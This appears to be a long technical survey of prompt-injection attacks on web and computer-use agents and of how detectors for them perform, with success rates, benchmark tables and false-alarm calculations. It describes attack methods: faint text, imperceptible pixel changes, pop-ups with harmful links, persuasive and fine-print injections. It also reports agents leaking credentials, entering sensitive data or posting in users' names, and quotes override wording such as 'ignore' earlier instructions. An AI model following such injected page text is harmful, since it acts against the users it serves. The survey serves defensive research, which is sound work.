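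A detector can in principle find instructions written in faint text, because the text's exact colour values differ from the background's even when people can't see the difference. It can increase the contrast before looking for letters. The detector has to be at least as sensitive to faint text as the model is, or the model will receive words that the detector missed. Low-contrast text is common on ordinary sites, but an instruction to an AI system in letters that no visitor could read is strong evidence of an attack.

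### Pixel changes without words

An attacker can also alter an image without adding text. Models that process images respond to patterns of small colour differences that mean nothing to people, and an attacker can search for a pattern that pushes a model towards a chosen output.

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, studied this with VWA-Adv, a set of 200 tasks published in June 2024. The attacker is an ordinary user of a site, such as a seller, who can change only their own product photo. The photo takes up less than 5% of the pixels the agent receives. A computer typically stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255. If $x_i$ is one of these values and $x'_i$ is its altered version, the changes had to satisfy

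$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le 16$

so no value could move by more than about 6% of the full range. Wu, Shah and colleagues take this limit from earlier research, where it is a common standard for changes that people can't perceive.

Attacks succeeded most often, 67% of the time, against an agent that ran on GPT-4V and used a separate model to caption photos. The attacker knew the captioning model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, the rate was 31%, even though 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message. In this design, the message reaches the main model as text, so a text detector could scan the caption.

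Success fell further without the captioning model. Without it, the researchers had to develop their changes to the photo on other openly available models and hope that GPT-4o would respond the same way. They succeeded in 19% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and in 10% when the agent used no captions. Every task began on the page with the altered photo, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent would never open that page.

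A small photo in a large screenshot has less influence on the model. In a simulated test, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with a photo 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot that also contained text describing the original photo, and 55% of the time with a photo 256 pixels wide in a 512-pixel screenshot without such text. The researchers suggest that mobile apps, where one picture can fill much of the screen, may be more vulnerable than web pages.

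In May 2025, Wang, Bloch and colleagues published WebInject, originally called EnvInjection, an attack that changes the pixels of the page itself, within almost the same limit. They tested it on 712 real and generated pages with five small open models. The agent produced exactly the action the attacker wanted in 96% to 98% of trials. Rewording the user's request made little difference.

The attacker in this study needs far more than a seller's account. They must control the page's code, know the model's parameters, and anticipate roughly what the user will ask and which monitor the agent will use. Someone who controls a whole page has simpler ways to deceive its visitors, so the main advantage of this attack is concealment. The changes are also fragile. Earlier methods calculated changes for the screenshot without allowing for the monitor's colour adjustment, and none of those changes worked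 when the researchers applied them to the page.

### Whether pixel changes work on closed models

Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't publish the parameters, so an attacker has to develop the image changes on open models and rely on transfer, the tendency of different models to react alike. Wang and colleagues did not test this, citing the computing power it would take. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025), which describes an attack meant to make models produce confused output, found that changes too small to see did not transfer.

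More recent papers report better transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes altered images that change how leading models interpret a picture or cause image moderation to fail, although it says the measured rates may not apply to every model or application. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports improved attacks on closed models. Keeping a model's weights private is therefore weak protection on its own against images altered to mislead it.

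Making a model misdescribe an image is easier than making an agent carry out a chosen action on a full page. In VWA-Adv, transferred image changes put the attacker's message in 38% of GPT-4o's captions, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 19% of cases. Similarly, in *AgentHijack* (2026), altered image patches often affected the model's output, but many of the resulting commands failed when the agent's software tried to interpret or run them. The patches also had to be trained for the particular model and software.

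The strongest evidence against complacency comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which tests a different technique. It reports high success rates for visual injections against commercial models that the researchers could reach only through public interfaces, and says earlier visual methods were far weaker on such models. For invisible changes to a web page, the best direct measurement on a closed model remains the 10% to 19% success rate that VWA-Adv reports against a model OpenAI released in 2024.

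### Matching the detector to the change

No single method suits all of these attacks, because the evidence in the screenshot differs.

| What the attacker adds | What a visitor notices | What a detector has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up, message or email | Readable words | Read the words and judge whether they fit the page and the user's task |
| Faint text | Little or nothing | Recover the letters, then read and judge them |
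| Small pixel changes | Nothing | Find an alteration that contains no words |

Reading the text on a page catches many visible attacks but doesn't help when an attack contains no words. The GPT-4o detector that Liu and colleagues tested caught most of the visible additions and almost none of the imperceptible changes. Judging a page by its appearance is a poor substitute for reading it. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark of injections in mobile apps, found that the realism of an injected screen didn't predict whether the attack would succeed, so a filter that looks for clumsy design would let effective attacks through.

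A detector can check for altered photos by comparing two descriptions of the same image. Wu, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and replace the original caption if the two disagreed. This cut the captioning attack's success rate from 31% to nearly zero, but it required many extra model calls because 70% of the pages had more than ten images. The researchers estimated that an attacker who also targeted the checking model could still succeed in up to 38% of cases.

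JailGuard, which compares descriptions of altered copies of an image, flagged 5.4% of WebInject's screenshots and 5.0% of harmless ones, hardly better than guessing. The page's code may offer better evidence, because WebInject adds code that redraws the page, which a detector could look for in the HTML. However, many legitimate pages also use scripts to draw graphics.

### Ordinary notices with harmful links

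Screenshots also leave out information that a detector could use, such as a link's destination, which is in the HTML but usually not on the screen. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested ordinary-looking pop-ups in which only the destination was harmful. The pop-ups asked the agent to sign in, confirm that it was human or grant a permission, and the button led to a download, a fake sign-in page or a fake permission page.

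They combined ten websites, six notices and three destinations to make 180 pages for each type of agent, and ran each page three times. The attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the sign-in page or granted the permission before any detector raised an alarm. With no defense, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of computer-use runs and 89.3% of browser-use runs.

Several of the same defenses had cut the success of VPI-Bench's openly harmful pop-ups to nearly zero, but most made almost no difference against the ordinary-looking notices. WARD, a detector designed to read both the screenshot and the HTML, left the browser-use rate at 87.0%, so access to the page's code doesn't help unless the detector uses the destination.

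SnapGuard did better at first, reducing attack success to 24.3% in computer use. Nearly all of its alarms came from measuring the image's visual complexity rather than from the words. When the attacker had up to ten attempts to adjust each page, attack success rose to 78.3%. Against all ten computer-use defenses, such an attacker succeeded 91.9% of the time on average.

The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the adjusted pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The rates may be much lower for leading commercial agents, which the study did not include. The finding about detectors depends less on the agent, because most detectors failed to flag the pages at all.

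Retraining WARD on the attack pages reduced the attacks' success rate to zero for both types of agent. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups in computer use and 76.7% in browser use, up from 1.1% for each. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A fake sign-in request can look exactly like a real one, in which case a detector can tell them apart only by checking where the button leads.

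## Why are some of the hardest cases in plain view?

Hiding an injection from people can make it easier for a detector to find. Visitors can't see a transparent form field, for example, but a detector can find the style rule in the HTML that makes it transparent. An injection written as a visible sentence in a customer review needs no such rule. If it also reads like the other reviews, a detector can use little besides its meaning to identify it.

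In WAInjectBench, PromptArmor caught nearly all of EIA's explicit instructions, which were in transparent text, but almost none of the pop-up text, which was in full view. It received only the words, so the styling could not have helped it. Detectors tested in 2025 also caught injections in code comments more easily than those in visible page footers.

### Several authors on one page

The kettle page could easily have four authors. The shop wrote the menus and buttons, a marketplace seller may have written the product description, a customer wrote the review, and an advertiser might supply a banner. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) sorts web content into the same four groups. Visitors can usually tell from the layout who wrote each part, but the model receives one stream of content with no standard field that identifies the author of each passage.

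An email has a sender field, and a code repository records an author for each commit. Either record can be false, and an email can quote other people, but software can check the listed sender or author before the model reads the text. For example, a mail filter can treat a stranger's message differently from a colleague's. The nearest equivalent on the web is the page's address, which on a shopping site identifies the shop but not the customer who wrote a review.

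Web pages contain informal clues to authorship, such as a "Reviews" heading or a descriptive name in the code. Villa and Tan looked for these clues on 5,664 pages, half from popular sites in Common Crawl and half from Mind2Web. A language model identified 90,408 passages, about 16 per page, that the site's own developers had not written. Only 1,086 enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and in 91% of those a clue came before that element. These counts depend on the model's accuracy, and an agent may not receive the same clues, because plain-text extraction usually keeps headings but drops names in the code.

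Villa and Tan's defense, Prismata, uses the clues to infer who wrote each part of a page. It then removes content that the user's task doesn't need and blocks actions outside the task. In tests with three kinds of pop-up, it cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it.

Prismata protects the agent mostly by restricting it, so Prismata doesn't have to recognise an injection. That works less well when the task requires the untrusted text. An agent looking for the best-reviewed kettle has to read the reviews, and Villa and Tan don't include fake reviews among the attacks Prismata can prevent. Knowing that a customer wrote a review doesn't establish whether it is honest.

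### Attacks from an ordinary user account

Many early studies gave the attacker control of a page's code. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, object that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without misleading an agent. They gave their attacker only a user account on working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker could write issue reports, posts and comments but could not add pop-ups, change the layout or edit anyone else's text.

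The researchers tested each agent on 84 cases, which combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the account's email address, with two harmless user tasks and two ways of delivering the instruction. Agents began to follow the attacker's instruction in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and software, but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%.

Evtimov and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the agents' limited skill, which they call "security through incompetence", and warn that more capable agents could be more dangerous. A later test by Villa and Tan does not support this. They ran 42 WASP cases on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, without their defense. The agent began to follow the attacker's instructions in only one case, where it also completed the attack. The test was small and used different agent software, but the newer model seems to have resisted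 the instructions rather than followed them more skilfully.

WASP's injections were visible and used urgent, openly commanding wording, but even these worked better when they referred to the user's task. When the system prompt warned about injections, GPT-4o began to follow 22.6% of the instructions that mentioned the task and 7.1% of the generic ones. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the rates were 50.0% and 32.1%.

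### Injections that offer to help

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested injections written as help with the user's task. The text was presented as a suggestion, a site notice or a clarification that would improve the result, rather than as an order to abandon the task. The researchers built a travel site about European cities, posted comments on it as a visitor could, and gave four agents ordinary jobs such as summarising a page. They describe nine kinds of harm, including false summaries, leaked passwords and posts in the user's name.

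In 20 trials for each combination of harm and model, the attacks on one agent program, Browser Use, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. These rates don't show how much the helpful wording contributed, because the researchers report no matching trials with blunt commands. The researchers also reworded some of the more complex injections to suit particular models. The models they name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

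*It's a TRAP!* reports lower success rates for injections that use persuasion. Across six models, these injections succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% with GPT-5 to 43% with DeepSeek-R1.

Shapira and colleagues observed that OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent with built-in injection detection, was less likely to warn the user when the injected text made a recommendation than when it gave a command. They did not measure detector recall or give counts, but the observation fits PromptArmor's lower recall on WASP comments that had been reworded to remove the explicit instructions.

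### The fine print

A privacy policy is another place where instructions can look normal. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made 234 test pages by altering the pages for 39 tasks on 19 real websites in six ways each. In the fine-print version, a pop-up displayed a long privacy policy that included harmful instructions and a plausible reason for collecting sensitive data. Another version added an unexplained form field for sensitive data, such as a credit score on an airline's booking page. All the agents worked from screenshots, and 39 people tried the same pages. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

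| Who did the task | Fine print | Unexplained field |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 77% |
| People | 90% | 74% |

The fine print worked better than the unexplained field for five of the six agents, in three cases by more than 40 percentage points. Chen, Ma and colleagues think the policy made the request seem like a normal part of the task. Operator had a low rate, but it often stopped or asked the user for confirmation, and it completed only 49% of the fine-print tasks.

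Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 then entered the inappropriate information. The paper concludes that human oversight offers limited protection, but these people were doing the tasks themselves, not supervising an agent. They also used a fictional person's details, which may have made them less careful, although they were told to avoid privacy violations.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on pages with manipulative designs. Supervision helped to avoid the manipulation, but it took more mental effort and narrowed people's attention to what the agent was doing. When the manipulation had an obvious result, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, 70% of participants noticed and corrected it. A supervisor may therefore catch an unwanted purchase more easily than a misleading sentence that the agent has read on the page.

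### The same sentence can be harmless or harmful

An injection is meant to divert an agent from what its user asked, so recognising one depends on facts that may not be on the page, including the user's request and the author's purpose. Suppose a notice on the kettle page tells customers to register their kettle on another website. Following the notice is part of the task if the user wants to activate the guarantee, but if the user asked only for the price, it would divert the agent and could send personal details to another company.

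*AgentWatcher* (2026) presents a rule-based injection monitor that takes this into account. The monitor receives the user's task along with the untrusted text, and under its rules, an instruction that the task requires is not an injection.

A detector that sees only the page can't apply such a rule. Let $L(x, p_u)$ be 1 if the text $x$ counts as an injection for an agent with the user prompt $p_u$, and 0 if it doesn't. A page-only detector computes some $D(x)$, which is the same for every user. If $x$ counts as an injection for a share $q$ of the agents that read it, the detector is wrong for a share $1-q$ of them when it flags $x$ and for a share $q$ when it doesn't. Its error rate on that text is therefore at least

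$\min(q, 1-q)$

If 100 agents read the notice and 30 of them have tasks that require it, the detector will make at least 30 mistakes. Better training can't reduce that minimum, because the detector's input doesn't include the agents' tasks.

This limit matters little for the most blatant attacks. Hardly any user who asks an agent to comment on an issue report also wants it to delete the project, so $q$ is close to 1 and the unavoidable error is close to zero. The limit matters more for steps that some tasks require and others don't, such as opening another site, creating an account or entering an email address.

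Telling the detector what the user asked removes this limit but doesn't fully solve the problem. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a detector that briefly summarises each task it finds in a text and compares it with the user's task. It treats related tasks as harmless and flags unrelated ones. Injections like those in *Mind the Web* are written to look related to the user's task, so a detector of this kind could miss them. Some detectors also use the page's context, and a later section examines how well they work.

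Users don't always make the limits of a task clear, either. In one of the *Mind the Web* demonstrations, the user asked Operator to summarise a page and to handle the whole job while they were away. Operator posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name, apparently treating it as part of the summary. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post without asking for confirmation when the user had not asked it to work unattended.

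Another of AgentWatcher's rules exempts content from a source that the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email don't count as injections. The rule is harder to apply to a web page with several authors. A user who names a shop's page may trust the shop without trusting everyone who has posted a review there.

Sometimes the user's task requires the agent to follow instructions on the page. In June 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security, reported that all six AI browsing tools it tested leaked login credentials after the user asked them to play a game on a malicious page. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not respond.

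Even a detector that is given the task may be unable to determine whether a statement is true. A notice that a page is out of date could be a lie or a useful correction, and the evidence needed to check it may be on another site. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It reports that filters that classify incoming text usually miss the most developed attacks.

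False statements don't always count as injections. For the adaptive attacks in BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues require a working instruction and record separately whether the text also invents facts relevant to the user's question. A fake review that only praises a bad kettle would not meet that requirement, although it could lead the agent to buy the kettle.

### Persuasion in emails and documents

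Persuasive injections also occur outside the web. OpenAI's main example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a staffing meeting and mixed ordinary work requests with instructions to send out an employee's details. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a related subject. A detector would have the same problem with this email as with a web page, because the user might have wanted help with such requests.

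OpenAI says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or taking harmful actions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) applies the same idea to web agents and proposes a defense based on consistency checks. If manipulation is the main difficulty, the text isn't much easier to detect in an email than on a web page.

The web still adds some difficulties of its own, most clearly mixed authorship. Shared documents and code repository discussions also have several authors, but those systems usually record who wrote each contribution. A web page may show a reviewer's name beside a review, but sites do this differently, and the name may be lost when the page is converted for the agent.

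Publishing on the web is also open. An attacker who uses email has to reach each inbox, and the mail provider can block the sender, but a single review can reach every agent that opens the page. The attacker usually doesn't know what each user asked for, which should make the injection less effective, as it did in WASP. But the attacker can make a good guess from the page, since most people who send an agent to a kettle page are probably comparing or buying kettles. Openness also helps defenders, because moderators and researchers can inspect a public review more easily than a private email.

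Web pages are also partly meant to direct their readers, for example to choose a size, accept the terms or sign in. Emails contain requests too, but an agent can often summarise an email without acting on it. On a web page, the agent usually has to follow some of the instructions to do what the user asked.

A defense could instead check what the agent is about to do. Shapira and colleagues propose, but did not test, a separate model that sees only the user's task and the agent's next action, so that text on the page can't manipulate it directly. This check suits software tools better than web pages, because a call to an email tool specifies the recipient, subject and body, which the second model could compare with the task. A web agent's action may be no more specific than "click element 101". Villa and Tan point out that the same kind of click could buy a product, reply to a reviewer or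 open an advertisement, and that only the page's content shows which.

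## Why do ordinary pages set off false alarms?

Most web pages contain harmless instructions. The kettle page might have a cookie notice with an "Accept all" button, a box labelled "Enter your postcode" and a few lines on how to descale the kettle. Software manuals contain commands for readers to copy and run. Articles about prompt injection quote typical attacks, so some of these articles turned up in the search by Khodayari and colleagues. A detector that mistakes any of this for an attack either blocks a page the agent needs or interrupts the user with a needless warning.

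### BrowseSafe's test pages

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, November 2025) introduced a benchmark designed around this problem. It has 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training detectors and 3,680 for testing them. The researchers, most of whom work at Perplexity, modelled the pages on 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. BrowseSafe++ later extended the benchmark.

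The benchmark's pages contain text from real websites, with identifying details removed, wrapped in HTML based on eight templates. They also contain distractors, harmless elements that resemble the places where attackers put injections. These include code comments, data attributes, hidden text for screen readers and hidden form fields that hold security tokens, all of which ordinary sites use. Software inserted some distractors, and a language model wrote others into the page's text. The last step was to add an injection to about half of the pages.

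Attacked and harmless pages both contain distractors, which are harmless elements that look like attacks, so a detector can't score well by treating every hidden form field as an attack. When the researchers trained their own models without distractors, the models memorised words that are common in attacks.

The researchers tested 23 versions of existing detectors and general models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of attacked pages flagged and the share of harmless pages passed. Across the 23 versions, it averaged 90.5% on pages without distractors and 81.3% on pages with three. With more distractors, up to 12, it stayed between 79.6% and 83.1%.

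These figures alone don't establish the paper's conclusion that many detectors mistake the structure of a complex page for malicious intent. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, and if the detectors tended to fail on the same pages, chance could shift that average by as much as nine points. Balanced accuracy also reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, so the drop could come from either.

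The false-positive rates can be worked out from the paper's other results, because the rate equals 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 78% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 87% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most reasoning | 86% | 27% |
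| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, most reasoning | 80% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe's own detector | 84% | 2% |

Some general models raised a false alarm on more than a quarter of the harmless pages. Reasoning before answering removed most of these errors for GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 4.5, but none for Haiku 4.5. (Sonnet's figures count its refusals to answer as alarms.) Reasoning also takes time. Sonnet 4.5 typically needed 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe's detector, a smaller model trained on the benchmark, needed less than a second.

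### Language, wording and placement

The same tests show which attacks were hardest to distinguish from the harmless text around them.

| Injection | Attacked test pages | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In a language other than English | 184 | 76.0% |
| Explicit wording | 1,109 | 84.6% |
| Indirect, professional wording | 340 | 78.1% |
| Wording disguised as ordinary content | 386 | 75.3% |
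| In an HTML comment | 127 | 90.9% |
| In text hidden by styling | 169 | 87.4% |
| In a visible paragraph | 1,028 | about 75% |
| In a visible footer | 15 | 69.1% |

If every row uses the same harmless pages, the differences in recall are twice as large as these gaps in balanced accuracy. The detectors would then have caught about 44 percentage points more of the injections in HTML comments than of those in footers. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that fifteen footers are too few for a reliable estimate. The comparison between HTML comments and visible paragraphs is more reliable, and the difference in recall there would be about 31 points.

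Placement may not explain all of this difference. The researchers inserted ready-made text into the hidden places, but had a language model rewrite the visible passages so that the injection fitted the page's subject and style. The visible injections were therefore also better disguised.

Ordinary pages set off false alarms because their visible paragraphs are full of advice and requests, which a detector can mistake for instructions to an agent. Making the detector more sensitive to these sentences causes it to flag more harmless ones. Orders are unusual in HTML comments, so a detector can flag them there with few false alarms.

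BrowseSafe attributes the low score on non-English attacks to the detectors' reliance on features of English. The other ten attack types averaged between 80.2% and 85.0%. BrowseSafe's own detector also did worst on non-English attacks, with a balanced accuracy of 82%.

That detector worked well on unfamiliar websites but less well on unfamiliar placements. Its F1 was 0.905 in the standard test, 0.935 on websites excluded from its training, and 0.788 on placements excluded from its training.

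### Words that trigger detectors

A single word can make a detector flag harmless text. Many attacks tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector may learn to associate "ignore" with attacks and then flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defense and introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure it, along with a detector meant to avoid it. The final version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector to match its new title.

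To find suspicious words, they ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless text by frequency. For each word $w$ they calculated

$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$

where $R_b$ is the word's rank in the harmless text and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large positive difference means that the word is much more typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked that all of them were safe.

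| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

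The clearest evidence that trigger words cause false alarms comes from ProtectAI's detector, which passed 86% of the other harmless text but only 57% of the NotInject sentences. PromptGuard and Deepset flagged most harmless text of any kind, so trigger words explain only some of their false alarms. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly every NotInject sentence but missed most attacks. The first version of PromptGuard flagged nearly everything, while PromptGuard-2 raised almost no false alarms on BrowseSafe's pages but missed more than three quarters of the attacks.

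To reduce the problem, Li and Liu tested their trained detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and trained the detector again from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed as harmless rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught from 76% to 77%. A standard method for correcting such biases did almost as well on NotInject but reduced the share of attacks caught to 66%.

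Some newer classifiers still react to trigger words, though far less. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a classifier called Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other classifiers showed smaller increases, and two flagged none of the sentences. Flagging none is only useful if the classifier also catches attacks, as Llama Guard 3's results show. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tests for both false alarms and missed attacks, using examples written for a particular context, and reports that training on such examples greatly reduced both.

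NotInject consists of short sentences, many of them questions a user might type. It includes no web pages, so its results show that over-defense doesn't depend on HTML or hidden text. An email containing one of these sentences could set off the same false alarm.

### Many passages on each page

A web page gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags a share $F$ of harmless passages and a page has $n$ of them, the chance of at least one false alarm on the page is

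$1 - (1 - F)^n$

if the errors are independent. This is how the combined detector tested by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, goes from a false-positive rate of about 2.5% per segment to 15.5% per page, at an average of 6.7 segments. On a page with 30 segments it would be 53%.

The 15.5% estimate assumes that errors are independent, but they may not be. A forum thread about prompt injection, for example, could set off several false alarms on a single page. This dataset has 806 segments from 120 pages, and the detector wrongly flagged 20 of the segments. It therefore wrongly flagged at most 20 pages, or 16.7%. The 15.5% estimate is close to that maximum, and the true figure could be much lower if the errors were clustered.

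Web page detectors are prone to false alarms because many of them scan long pages in pieces. Some pages in the BrowseSafe benchmark are as long as 80,000 tokens, and BrowseSafe's detector flags the whole page if it flags any piece. This rule helps catch a short injection in a long page, but mistakenly flagging one harmless piece is enough to block the whole page.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pages a task involves. In the October 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless HTML pages, and BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on the benchmark, flagged 1.35%. If errors are independent, an agent that opens 20 harmless pages would finish without a false alarm 5% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 76% of the time with BrowseSafe-Guard.

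### Few attacks among many pages

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong, as in the earlier example of 100 attacks among 10,000 pages. Let $\pi$ be the share of pages that contain an injection, $R$ the detector's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate per page. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is then

$\dfrac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$

For illustration, we can assume that one page in 1,000 contains an injection. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, each detector's recall on HTML equals 2 × accuracy − 1 + the false-positive rate. Recall is therefore 0.965 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.980 for BrowseSafe-Guard.

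| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 pages | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.965 | 0.143 | 143 | 0.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.980 | 0.0135 | 13 | 7% |

Someone whose agent opens 50 pages a day would encounter one attack about every 20 days. In that time, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 143 false alarms and BrowseSafe-Guard about 13. A detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, less than a tenth of BrowseSafe-Guard's, for half of its alarms to be right.

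Attacks may be much rarer than one page in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at about one in 124,000 addresses. However, their search could detect only familiar wording, and the pages that agents visit may differ from those in a general crawl.

Chen and colleagues collected data in which most of a detector's alarms appear to have been false. They started with about 603,000 pages that the detector had flagged while a real browser agent was working, and added a sample of pages that contained suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left about 1.09 million pages. Three language models then voted on each page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) had enough votes to count as containing an injection. Even if the detector had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its alarms would have been correct. The vote required broad agreement, however, so it may have excluded some real injections.

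### Raising the threshold

Many detectors raise an alarm when a page's score passes a threshold. An operator who receives too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but more attacks will then get through. *PIGuard onnx*, a page for developers who use a converted version of the PIGuard detector, recommends a threshold of 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues chose a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 1%. They say that accepting a rate of 5% or 10% would catch significantly more attacks, which could suit systems that handle alarms more efficiently.

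A stricter threshold for flagging pages reduces BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarms but can make it miss more attacks. On pages converted to Markdown, the false-positive rate fell from 7.4% to 0.9%, while the share of attacks missed, calculated from the published F1 scores, rose from about 6% to 16%. On HTML, where the detector separates attacked from harmless pages more clearly, the share missed rose by less than one percentage point.

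A low threshold can also stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. When Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard to block pages before an agent read them, it blocked 6.9% of the harmless ones. With no attack present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%, almost one lost task for each wrongly blocked page. An operator could show the user a warning instead, but people who see more than ten false warnings for each real one will probably start to dismiss them.

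General language models are harder to adjust because they usually answer yes or no, without a reliable score. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector by sending only borderline pages to a slower reasoning model. This would limit the extra delay to a small share of pages, but it would miss any attack that the first detector scores as clearly safe.

### Emails and tool results

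Software tools often return short results in a fixed format. A tool that checks a bank balance might return an account number, an amount and a date. Such a result contains few harmless instructions that could set off a false alarm, and an operator can write strict rules for what each field may contain. Tools that return search results or whole documents don't have these advantages.

Emails are more varied, and many contain requests or links to click. But a typical personal email has one author and one subject, while a shop page combines menus, product details, reviews, advertisements and legal notices. Code repositories are more like web pages because their installation guides consist largely of instructions and commands.

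A page with more passages gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues' combined detector wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless emails and messages but only 1.3% of harmless web-text segments. If errors are independent, a page with three such segments is still more likely to set off an alarm than one email, and a page with 6.7 segments has an 8.6% chance of doing so. The rate for emails and messages is uncertain because it comes from only six false alarms among 173 items.

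False alarms also add up when an agent reads a whole inbox. At a rate of 3.5% per email, 50 harmless emails would produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time. If one email were blocked, the agent could still read the other 49. But when a detector blocks a web page because of one customer's review, the agent also loses the price, the delivery terms and the button it needs to buy the kettle.

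## How well do detectors built for web pages work?

The best detectors built for web pages catch more than 90% of the injections in their own benchmarks and raise fewer false alarms than most general language models. But those benchmarks leave out some of the hardest cases, including injections that appear in only one view of a page.

### Attacked and clean copies of the same page

Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++ from 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a browser agent read during everyday use between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 injections come from the original BrowseSafe. A language model rewrote the text around each injection, replacing names, brands and personal details with invented ones, but left the injection unchanged. The researchers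 used 29,500 pairs for training and 9,175 for testing.

When attacked and harmless pages come from different sources, a detector can score well by learning differences in subject or layout. Pairing each attacked page with a clean copy of itself prevents this, because both have the same subject and layout.

The researchers used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a set of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The detector gives each page $x$ a score $f(x)$. A positive score means that an injection is more likely than not. If $x^+$ is the attacked page and $x^-$ its clean copy, training minimises

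$\frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+), 1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-), 0)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-))$

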